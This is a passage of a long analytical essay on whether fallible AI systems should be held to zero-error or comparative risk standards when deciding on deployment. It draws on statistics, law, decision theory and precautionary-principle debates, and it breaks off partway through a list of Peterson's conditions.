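# Zero-error standards and comparative risk in decisions to deploy fallible AI

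## The deployment decision and the terms needed to describe it

A deployment decision is a decision about whether to let an artificial intelligence system work on real cases. A hospital decides whether software may read its scans, a transport regulator decides whether a driverless car may carry passengers, and a shop decides whether an AI agent may pay refunds without asking a clerk. The people deciding nearly always know beforehand that the system will make some errors and that some of those errors will do harm, and they may have a fair estimate of the rate. They can allow the system, refuse it, or restrict it, for instance to easy cases or to work that a person checks. People disagree about whether the certainty of some harmful errors is reason enough to refuse, or whether those errors matter only in comparison with the errors of whoever would otherwise do the work.

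The decision to deploy applies to a whole system, not just the AI model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, defines the system as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and working context. The same language model may be harmless as a drafting aid but cause financial losses once it can move money, so an error rate measured on the model alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy the system. Harm can also occur without any error, through misuse or through behaviour the designers intended, and Srivastava treats these cases separately from harm caused by failure.

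### Why some errors remain

Residual error means the errors a system still makes after its builders have made every feasible improvement. One source is limited data. A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples, but many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied language models that had completed only their initial training on text. They proved that if such a model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text, its error rate on patternless facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

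The proof relies on an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates statements can be used to judge them, by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a set probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when judging. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the 364 false dates, so no model can do well at either task. The proof assumes training text free of mistakes, but real text contains them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that false or mislabelled examples set a minimum error rate that no amount of equally noisy data can remove, and that facts about the world keep accumulating after the training data stop.

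Models also encounter cases unlike those in their training data. A model trained on scans from one hospital's machines may misread scans from another's, and a language model that answers a question well in its usual form may answer it wrongly in an unusual one.

Some inputs do not determine the right answer. If a tumour and a harmless cyst look the same on a scan, any rule that classifies them from the image alone will be wrong about one of them. Kalai and colleagues give a clearer example from the language models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model receives only "out of" in both cases. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. Using more of the preceding text fixed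 this problem. A biopsy might likewise distinguish the tumour from the cyst, but the scan reader has to answer from the image.

None of this proves that every conceivable system must give wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues reject that stronger claim. A program with a database of checked answers and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and never state a falsehood, but it would have to reply "I don't know" to everything else. A test can make this trade-off explicit by giving one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence exceeds t; with t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found a related trade-off in an idealised setting, where an algorithm must keep producing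 valid sentences of a language it has to work out from examples. Algorithms that may go on erring for ever, even at a rate that shrinks to zero, can handle collections of languages that no algorithm can handle if it must eventually stop erring. Engineering therefore cannot remove error from a system that has to answer across an open range of cases. If the system declines the hard cases, either somebody else must handle them or they go unanswered.

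### What a clean test shows

Testing can put an upper limit on an error rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. If a system does harm in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent test cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, because after n operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence.

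*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, may still do harm on as much as 0.6% of such prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. More trials without a failure lower the highest rate that remains plausible, but never to zero.

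Kaur aims partly to defend such tests, and the defence succeeds for common harms. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Clean results are therefore weakest as evidence about the rarest harms, which include some of the worst.

All these figures are reliable only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, states that a certified failure rate holds only for inputs inside the tested domain.

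### False positives and false negatives

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups, such as ill and healthy or fraudulent and honest. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is. Most of these systems give each case a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive.

Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a cancer. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

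| Setting | Missed cancers | False alarms | Share of all scans misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every scan | 0 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Low threshold | 5 | 990 | 9.95% |
| High threshold | 20 | 198 | 2.18% |
| Flag no scan | 100 | 0 | 1% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one gives 792 fewer healthy people a false alarm but misses 15 more cancers. Better software or sharper images could reduce both kinds of error at once. Without such improvements, reducing one kind usually increases the other, and the operators can eliminate either kind only by making the system useless. The setting in the last row misreads the fewest scans but finds no cancers, so a low error rate does not by itself show that a system is useful.

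How much weight each kind of error deserves depends on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a possible defect in an aircraft engine. Grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay, while flying a defective one could kill everyone aboard, so hardly anyone disputes that the airline should accept more false positives. Scientists deciding what to believe, by contrast, usually try hardest to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist. In disputes over chemicals and health, people disagree about the right balance between the two errors.

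### Error rate, severity, exposure and expected harm

Weighing the two kinds of error takes three quantities. The error rate is the probability that a given kind of error occurs in one use of the system. Severity is the size of the harm that such an error does on average. Exposure is the number of uses, or of people, subject to the system. Expected harm combines them:

expected harm = n × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

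Here n is the exposure, and each kind of error contributes its rate p times its severity s. If a false alarm in the scan example counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as 100, the low threshold has an expected harm of 10,000 × (0.099 × 1 + 0.0005 × 100), or 1,490 units. The high threshold has an expected harm of 2,198 units, although it makes fewer than a quarter as many errors. This ranking depends on the weight of 100, which cannot be determined by testing the software. If a missed cancer counted as fewer than about 53 false alarms, the high threshold would do less harm.

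The number of harmful errors depends on exposure, meaning how many times the system is used, as much as on the error rate. At a rate of one harmful error per 100,000 uses, a small clinic may never have one, while a service with a billion uses a day would produce ten thousand daily.

Not every error causes harm. Srivastava accounts for this by multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that it gets past the safeguards and hurts someone, and then by the expected severity of that harm. If a second reader catches half of the missed cancers in time, the software's error rate stays the same, but the expected harm from misses falls by half. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) gives a similar formula in its glossary, multiplying the probability of a hazard by the probability that someone is exposed to it and by the expected damage if both happen.

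Expected harm is one way to combine probability and severity, but there are others. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines risk as the "combination" of the two without requiring that they be multiplied. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act uses the same definition. The guide also states that every product carries some residual risk, the risk left after protective measures, and defines "safety" as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Article 9 of the Act follows that approach for high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and bring what remains to a level "judged to be acceptable".

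Multiplying probability by severity also loses information. A system that is sure to kill one person a year and a system with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people have the same expected harm, but few people would call them equally acceptable. The Society for Risk Analysis cautions that expected values can inform decisions about large populations but may mislead elsewhere. Some harms, such as lost trust, have no natural unit, so Srivastava assesses them separately instead of assigning them numbers.

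### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The formula for expected harm requires a list of possible errors and a probability for each. Decision theorists classify decisions by how much of this information the decision-maker has, and they use "risk" in a narrower sense than the AI Act does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines a decision under risk as one where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. In a decision under uncertainty, the outcomes are known but reliable probabilities are not. In a decision under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

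The decision to deploy a stop-sign detector comes close to a decision under risk, in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which engineers show the detector 100,000 representative images of stop signs on German streets and accept it if it misses fewer than 149. The test supports an upper bound on the probability of a specific failure, missing a stop sign. Calling this a decision under risk is still a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that only idealised dice and coins have exactly known probabilities, and that treating an estimate as known is a choice, more defensible for a component with a long record than for a new one. That choice becomes harder to defend if the manufacturer sells the detector in another country, because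 the test images came from German streets.

A language model that might give a would-be attacker working help with a biological weapon is an example of uncertainty. The outcome is known, but Kaur describes the base rates for harms of this class as contested and largely unmeasured. Kaur also calculates that, for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

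Developers usually release AI agents that can use tools and act over long sessions without knowing all the ways they can fail. A developer who has seen an agent delete a database can guard against a repeat, but other kinds of failure may not have appeared yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address these unseen failures by adapting a statistical method from 1953 that can estimate, for example, how likely the next animal a naturalist meets is to belong to a new species. Their version gives a running upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop testing. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had distinguished 538 kinds of failure. Getting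 the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

This is progress, because it estimates how often new kinds of failure will appear even though nobody can describe them yet. It does not estimate their severity, however, and expected harm cannot be calculated without that. The estimate also requires that the test sessions resemble later use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that knowing the probability that an electrical system will fail does not give an overview of everything that can go wrong with it, including fires and electrical accidents. Precautionary principles, which concern action against serious threats before their causes or likelihood are established, are one proposal for making decisions despite such gaps.

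There are two competing standards for deciding when to deploy a system that can make errors. A zero-error standard forbids deployment while the system can still make a specified kind of harmful error. A comparative standard allows deployment if the system's risks are no worse than those of a stated alternative, called the baseline, such as the average human worker or no service at all.

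## The zero-error standard and the argument for it

The usual case for a zero-error standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system will cause serious harm by error.
2. Its builders cannot eliminate those errors.
3. Nobody may use anything that will foreseeably cause serious harm by error.
4. Therefore, nobody may use the system.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. It would be valid even without the claim that builders cannot eliminate the errors, which only rules out the reply that they should fix the system before releasing it. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, a general ban on foreseeable harm by error, though the two factual premises are also less secure than they look.

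### Testing the premises

Whether a system will cause serious harm depends on how much it is used as well as on its error rate, so the first premise is nearly certain for a national service but may well be false for a small trial. The premise also concerns only the harm a system does, without subtracting the harm it prevents. Software that misses ten cancers a radiologist would have caught still causes serious harm by error, even if it catches fifty that the radiologist would have missed.

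Builders cannot eliminate every error from a system that has to handle an open range of cases, but they can often eliminate a particular kind of error. For example, a shop can stop its AI agent from refunding more than £50 by having the payment software reject any larger refund the agent requests. Where builders can remove a dangerous kind of error at modest cost, it is sensible to demand that they do so before release.

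It is also odd to refuse a system because its errors are unavoidable, since people usually treat unavoidability as an excuse. A surgeon who loses a patient to a complication that nobody could have prevented has done nothing wrong, unlike one who skipped a check. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that excuses concern blame for harm already done, whereas a deployment decision concerns whether to start at all. But the argument then depends entirely on the general ban.

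The ban would also rule out surgery and driving, since every surgeon who operates for long enough will seriously injure someone by mistake, and so will some drivers in any large group. Health authorities also foresee that a large vaccination programme will cause a few serious reactions. These are side effects rather than mistakes, but it would be strange to forbid foreseeable harm from a mistake while allowing the same harm from a side effect. Hardly anyone accepts the ban as it stands, because it would mean giving up surgery, driving and vaccination.

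Defenders of the zero-error standard might apply it only to machines. They would then need to explain why a machine's error matters when an equally harmful human error does not. They could argue that one fault can repeat across thousands of copies of a system, and that it may be hard to say who should be held responsible for an error. Because both problems are matters of degree, they could justify allowing machines fewer errors than people, but it is hard to see how they could justify allowing none.

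The ban also doesn't help decide who should do the work. If a hospital may not use software that will miss some cancers, the same rule excludes radiologists, who will also miss some. Applying the rule to both would leave the scans unread, and the hospital would miss all the cancers they show.

### Four meanings of "zero"

People use "zero" for at least four different demands. The objection about surgeons and drivers refutes the demand for zero errors as a condition of deployment, but not all of the others. That demand is the zero-error standard proper, and it depends on the general ban.

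Zero can also be a long-term goal. Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, aims for a road system in which nobody dies or is seriously injured. Sweden has kept its roads open in the meantime, and treats a death as a reason to redesign a junction or lower a speed limit. The objection does not apply to this kind of goal, which is compatible with a comparative standard. A hospital can adopt software because it misses fewer cancers than the present service and still press the supplier to reduce the misses further.

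Hospitals have zero tolerance for one avoidable type of error, operating on the wrong side of the body. Such a standard is defensible if the people in charge can prevent the error without causing something worse. Flagging every scan, for example, would prevent missed findings but do more harm overall. Error-free tests cannot guarantee that an error will never happen, so the assurance has to come from the system's design. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it by mistake unless the permission system fails.

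Finally, regulators sometimes treat a small enough risk as if it were zero. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally counted a pesticide's risk as negligible if it added no more than a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. If 300 million people faced that added risk, about 300 of them would get cancer because of it. A threshold like this works well for deciding which risks need no further justification. Using it as the limit for every activity is open to the same objection as before, because most surgery is much riskier than one in a million, and people accept it for its benefits.

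Such thresholds are also hard to verify. The philosopher Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for common diseases, even the most sensitive population studies may fail to detect an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100. The limits usually proposed for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Regulators fill the gap with extrapolation and safety factors. AI developers face a similar problem. By the rule of three, they would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million.

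### A right not to be exposed to risk

The best defence of the general ban starts from consent. A surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation, but a pedestrian has not agreed to share the street with a driverless car, and a job applicant may not know that software sorted the applications. If people have a right not to be harmed by others, it seems a small step to a right not to be put at risk of harm. Benefits to other people would then be irrelevant, because they do not address the claim of the person at risk.

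Hansson supports the intuition behind this with an invented case. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not, so a manager who simply minimised expected harm, without regard to who bears the risk, would send him. Hansson argues that a rational manager may refuse to, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

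It is unclear how small a risk the right covers. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who gave individual rights a central place in political theory, asked in 1974 whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights-violating harm also violates the right. If it does, almost everything would be forbidden. Driving through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed by a car, and heating a house with coal slightly raises the neighbours' risk of illness. Asking for consent does not solve the problem, because everyone affected would have to agree and any one of them could refuse. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

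A natural fix is to say that the right no longer applies when the probability of harm is low enough, but Nozick did not think a theory of rights could set that threshold. In the tradition he was discussing, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. Since that tradition sets no minimum size of harm, it would be odd for it to set a minimum probability. Hansson agrees that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory.

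Hansson's own solution keeps the right but lets other considerations override it. He reaches it by testing a series of rules. A rule that allows any risk whose total benefits are greater would let one person be endangered for another's benefit. A rule that requires each risk to benefit the person exposed would prohibit all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for her. Hansson therefore considers whole systems in which people exchange risks and benefits. Drivers accept the risks they impose on each other. A person may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while using the product of a factory that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood. But a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust, as when a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore permits exposing a person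 to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson's test is much more permissive than the general ban, but in some cases it is stricter than a comparative standard. A bank might replace its fraud clerks with software that makes fewer mistakes in total. Nearly all the remaining mistakes fall on recent migrants, whose accounts the software keeps freezing because their payments look unusual, while other customers benefit from the savings. The bank could pass a test of total risk and still fail Hansson's. He also insists that the right is overridden, not cancelled. A company that is permitted to expose people to a risk therefore plausibly still owes them something, such as continued efforts to reduce the risk, or compensation when an error hurts them.

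Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and its main terms need refining, especially "advantage", which depends on what the system is compared with. His example of the lower class shows that life outside society is too low a baseline, and a company could set an equally low one by comparing its product with no service at all.

If Hansson's rule replaces the general ban, the zero-error argument is no longer valid. Its conclusion would follow only if the deployment were unfair to the people exposed to its risks or did not benefit them, and neither follows from the fact that the system will make some errors.

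### Zero risk in law

In 1958 the US Congress set a zero-tolerance standard for food additives that cause cancer. The Delaney Clause provides that no additive counts as safe if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit appeals ruling that enforced the clause against the EPA, recounts its history. Regulators had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food, and Congressman James Delaney wanted the door to such exceptions "slammed shut and locked". His rule had a reasonable basis at the time, because scientists testified that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. If nobody can tell a tiny risk from a large one, there is a case for banning both.

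By 1988 the EPA believed it could tell them apart. It had found that four permitted pesticides caused cancer, but it judged the risk negligible and left the permits in place. The court set that decision aside because it read the clause as giving the agency no discretion once it had found that a substance caused cancer, however small the risk.

The EPA's best argument was that the strict reading could favour the more dangerous pesticide. The agency could set a permitted level of residue for raw crops even if the pesticide caused cancer, and processed food could lawfully contain residue up to the same level. The clause applied only if processing concentrated the residue beyond that level, as can happen when grapes become raisins. A weak carcinogen that became concentrated was therefore illegal, while a stronger one that did not could stay on the market. The judges did not deny this, but held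 that any change was up to Congress. The strict reading could also affect fresh produce, because under an EPA policy that GAO describes, the agency had to cancel the raw-food permit of any pesticide that could not get one for processed food.

Congress made the change in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and set one standard for raw and processed food, a reasonable certainty that no harm will result. The clause still covers other additives. The pesticide episode shows a weakness of zero rules that is separate from their strictness. They apply only to what their wording covers, and larger risks may fall just outside it. A hospital would make the same mistake if it banned diagnostic software that had ever missed a stroke but let its doctors use a general-purpose chatbot for the same cases.

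The U.S. Supreme Court considered a related policy in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless there was clear proof of one, and it set limits as low as industry could feasibly go. It therefore cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, joined on this point by three of the other eight justices, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He concluded that OSHA had to show a significant risk before setting a limit. OSHA also did not fully apply its own reasoning, since it chose 1 part per million partly so that employers would not have to remove benzene at levels little above those in ordinary outdoor air.

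Stevens rejected a zero-risk standard but left it to the agency to decide which risks were significant. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Industry evidence put deaths under the existing benzene limit at no more than two every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most one worker in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, a risk far closer to the petrol example than to the water. Stevens allowed the agency to err on the side of protection if reputable science supported its assumptions.

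In 2002 the European Union's Court of First Instance also rejected zero risk as a lawful aim, but it upheld a total ban on a product. The EU had banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, for fear that resistant bacteria would pass to people, though nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, complained that the EU was pursuing "zero risk". According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reproduced in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges agreed that authorities may not set the acceptable level of risk at zero or act on mere conjecture. They still upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk from Pfizer's drug. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the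 court's case law, quotes the judgment as saying that authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" before they act.

The EU's AI Act follows the same approach. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep residual risk acceptable and to test the systems against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. Such thresholds make sense only if some failures are tolerable. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the instructions for use must declare, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

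None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

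Article 9 does not specify who judges the risk acceptable or how low it must be. The Commission's original proposal required that "any" residual risk be acceptable, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called unworkable without some allowance for reasonableness and cost. The final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the requirement using the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. British nuclear regulators already use that principle. According to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, it requires a plant's operator to show that any further reduction in risk would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. Under such a test, a known residual error is acceptable only until somebody finds an affordable way to remove it.

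### Comparing a real system with an ideal one

The economist Harold Demsetz described the general mistake in zero-error arguments in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. He criticized economists who compare an existing market with a perfect one, find a gap, and conclude that the market is inefficient, a method he called the nirvana approach. He argued that people can choose only between imperfect arrangements, so economists should compare those.

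Demsetz thought the nirvana approach prone to three fallacies, and each has a counterpart in decisions about AI. Rejecting scan-reading software because it misses cancers, without asking how many radiologists miss, would be the "grass is greener" fallacy. A hospital commits the "free lunch" fallacy if it requires a doctor to review every result but doesn't count the hours this takes away from patients. If it also assumes that the reviewers will stay alert through thousands of correct results, it commits the "people could be different" fallacy. Demsetz still accepted that an analyst may measure how far each real option falls short of an ideal and choose the one that comes closest. Zero errors can therefore be a benchmark for comparing options without being a requirement for deployment.

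His objection works only against critics who compare a system with an ideal, and some compare it with a better real option. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less than human drivers, but calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Its alternative is public transport, and it cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. Buses and trains exist, so preferring them is not nirvana thinking. A supporter of the taxis would have to argue about whether a city can provide enough public transport, and how soon. The objection also fails against someone who proposes using the system only for easy cases, or waiting six months for a version that has already done better in trials.

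Showing that a critic has compared a system with perfection also does not prove that the system is the best option available. Someone still has to examine the alternatives, which is hard to do. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz himself failed to do so two years before he raised this objection, in a famous paper on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but, in Cole's view, analysed only one. The objection also does not answer the argument from rights. A pedestrian who says that nobody may put her in danger without her agreement is making a claim about what others owe her, and that claim needs an answer like Hansson's.

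The US Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, made a complaint like Demsetz's in July 2026. In its statement *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 people a year on American roads. He said the standard should be "progress, not perfection", but he also wanted officials to have the data and powers to monitor the cars and deal with new problems. Streetsblog disagrees with him about how high the standard should be, but does not ask for zero crashes either.

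The case for limits close to zero is stronger for advanced AI. Behrens and Özcan want governments to set strict risk thresholds for it, as they do for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, because they think it could cause large-scale, irreversible harm that is hard to predict. In their nuclear example, US reactor operators must keep the estimated risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that of a large release of radiation below 1 in a million. These limits are close to zero, but a country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the first limit, should still expect a damaged core about once a century. They also report that regulators in these industries weigh a technology's advantages when they decide what risk to accept.

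Adkins and the advocates of nuclear-style limits can both be right, because a city can absorb separate car crashes and learn from them, but it can't do the same with an irreversible disaster. But a limit of one in a million is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. Reactor engineers can estimate it from the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable record for the disasters that worry Behrens and Özcan most, so they cannot yet show whether their systems meet such a limit.

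## What the precautionary principle does and does not require

Environmental regulators often have to decide about threats that nobody can yet estimate, and the precautionary principle grew out of their past failures. Governments disregarded the danger of asbestos because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was too late to prevent severe harm. Supporters of the principle want to stop doubt from delaying protection in this way. A regulator who refuses an AI system because it will make mistakes may also appeal to it. Whether that appeal works depends on what the principle requires and whether it covers a known error rate.

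### Two formulations and their common structure

In 1992, 172 countries adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Principle 15 bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle is the standard example of weak precaution because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action.

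A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further than the Rio Declaration at the 1998 Wingspread conference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They left out Rio's conditions that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective, and they placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They also called for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative.

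Both formulations have three parts, a structure that the philosopher Neil Manson described in 2002 and that Steel builds on in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A damage condition specifies what kind of harm counts, and a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of that harm is enough. If a threat meets both conditions, the principle recommends a remedy. Changing any of the three parts produces a different principle, as two of Steel's examples show.

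| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of certainty |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
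| Steel's stricter example | Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the activity |
| Steel's milder example | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Substitute an alternative if feasible |

Someone who says that hospitals should not use a medical AI because it might hurt patients is applying the strictest version of the precautionary principle, in which any harm counts, a bare possibility is enough evidence, and the remedy is a ban. The Rio Declaration does not support that version, and the Wingspread Statement supports it only in part, since the measures it calls for need not be bans.

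### Rule of action, standard of evidence, procedure

People also use precautionary principles for different purposes. A precautionary principle can be a rule of action for choosing between options, such as a rule to reject any system that could cause a catastrophe. It can be a standard of evidence, which sets what a decision-maker should assume while the facts are unclear. It can also be a procedure for reaching the decision, which covers who must supply the evidence and which arguments the decision-maker may accept.

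The standard of evidence is controversial because it seems to distort regulators' beliefs by giving more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that distinguishes what regulators believe from what they assume when making a decision. Toxicologists usually set an acceptable dose for people by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100. The factor is a default that they replace when they get better data, not a claim that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. A hospital could likewise plan for the highest error rate that its tests have not ruled out, without believing that the true rate is that high.

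The best-known objections to the precautionary principle apply mainly to its use as a rule of action, and a critic of AI deployment has to use it that way to justify a ban.

### The paralysis objection and the dilemma

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in 2003. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, takes the strong principle to demand regulation of every possible risk to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He adds only that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. He does not complain that this rule is too cautious. He argues that it gives no guidance at all:

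1. The rule forbids any step that creates a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Allowing a new product creates such a risk.
3. Restricting the product also creates one, because people lose its benefits or turn to something more dangerous.
4. The rule therefore forbids allowing the product, restricting it, and everything in between.

His most familiar example is the testing of new medicines. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep good drugs from patients who need them, so precaution gives a regulator reasons both to demand the trials and to shorten them. A ban on nuclear power could similarly increase the use of coal.

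Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more than an equal forgone gain, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than about larger familiar ones. Both habits would favour a ban on diagnostic software, because a death that follows a program's mistake is a new kind of loss, while a death on a waiting list seems normal.

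He accepts weak versions such as Rio's but calls them a truism, since no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking a precaution. Steel combines the two criticisms into what he calls the dilemma objection, which holds that weak versions are true but trivial, and that strong versions are incoherent because they recommend against the measures they require.

Critics exaggerate when they call the weak precautionary principle trivial. Sunstein himself cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. American law on industrial chemicals came close to the same attitude. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and had managed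 to restrict five in 35 years. Steel adds that weak precaution limits the methods a regulator may use, because relying on a method that needs numerical probabilities when nobody has any turns uncertainty into a reason for delay. An agency that ignored a plausible danger from an AI system until somebody had quantified it would therefore violate even the weak principle. However, the weak principle never requires a ban, so it offers little support to someone arguing for one.

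### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that the precautionary principle fails as a rule of action because nobody can follow it and also meet other requirements of rational choice that are hard to give up. He did not claim that the principle contradicts itself. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) gives short proofs of Peterson's two theorems in a more general form.

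The first theorem concerns a rule on which the option less likely to end in catastrophe is the one to choose, and two options equally likely to end in catastrophe are equally good. Suppose options A and B each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe. A has a 1.5% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and a 0.5% chance of causing a million. B has a 0.5% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and a 1.5% chance of causing a million. A is clearly better because the worse disaster is less likely, but the rule treats the two options as equally good. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore has to deny that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. As Stewart acknowledges, a supporter of precaution can avoid this problem by dropping the part of the rule that covers equally likely catastrophes.

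Peterson's second theorem has no such clause. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

1. **Precaution.** If two options could each end in an equally bad catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and one option is sufficiently more likely to end that way, choose the other.
2. **Trade-off.** If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
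3. **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. **Ordering.** The decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking contains no circles.

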